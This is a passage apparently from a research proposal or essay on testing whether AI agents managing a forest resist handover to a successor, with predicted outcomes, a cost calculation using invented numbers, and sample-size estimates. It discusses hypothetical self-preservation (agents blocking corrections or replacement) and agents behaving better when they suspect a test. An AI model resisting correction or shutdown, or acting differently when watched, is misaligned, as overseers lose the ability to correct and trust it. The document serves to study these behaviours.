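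Halfway through each run, the company would announce a successor and state clearly that the handover takes priority over all other work. The successor would grow more timber in half the runs, and protect birds and grow less timber in the other half. The main explanations of resistance predict different results for this test.

| Explanation of resistance | Successor grows more timber | Successor protects birds |
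|---|---|---|
| Unclear instructions | Agent accepts at every stake | Agent accepts at every stake |
| Long-run goal | Agent accepts more readily as its stake grows | Agent resists more as its stake grows |
| Survival drive | Agent resists at every stake | Agent resists at every stake |

A test for mistaken resistance could use a third successor that would grow more timber, while showing the agent misleading evidence that it would grow less. If agents with larger stakes then resisted more, they would be harming the company while trying to help it.

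The researchers would also have to measure how well each agent manages the forest when nobody tries to replace it, because an agent that stops work at the slightest excuse would accept every correction but be useless. Suppose, with invented numbers, that agents score 60 points with no stake, 80 with a moderate one and 85 with a large one, and that they block 0%, 1% and 5% of necessary corrections. If every run needs one correction and blocking it loses the company 500 points, the agents are worth 60, 75 and 60 points on average, so value rises and then falls. If blocking it loses only 100 points, they are worth 60, 79 and 80, so value no longer falls. The shape of the curve would therefore depend on how much harm a blocked correction does as well as on how the agents behave.

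Resistance may be rare, so the experiment would have to be large. Researchers would need about 2,300 runs in each condition to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the rate of resistance from 1% to 2% at the usual 5% significance level. Testing 20 combinations with each of the first two successors would take more than 90,000 runs. That is a lot, but OpenAI simulated over 54,000 tasks with each of two models to compare Astra and Sol.

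Agents that recognise they are being tested are a bigger problem than the number of runs. If they were equally suspicious in every condition, the measured rate of resistance might be too low, but the differences between stakes could still be informative. But an agent with full control of its own computers might find the situation more suspicious than one that only gives advice, and behave better as a result. Researchers would have to record signs of suspicion in every condition and make the handover look as routine as possible.
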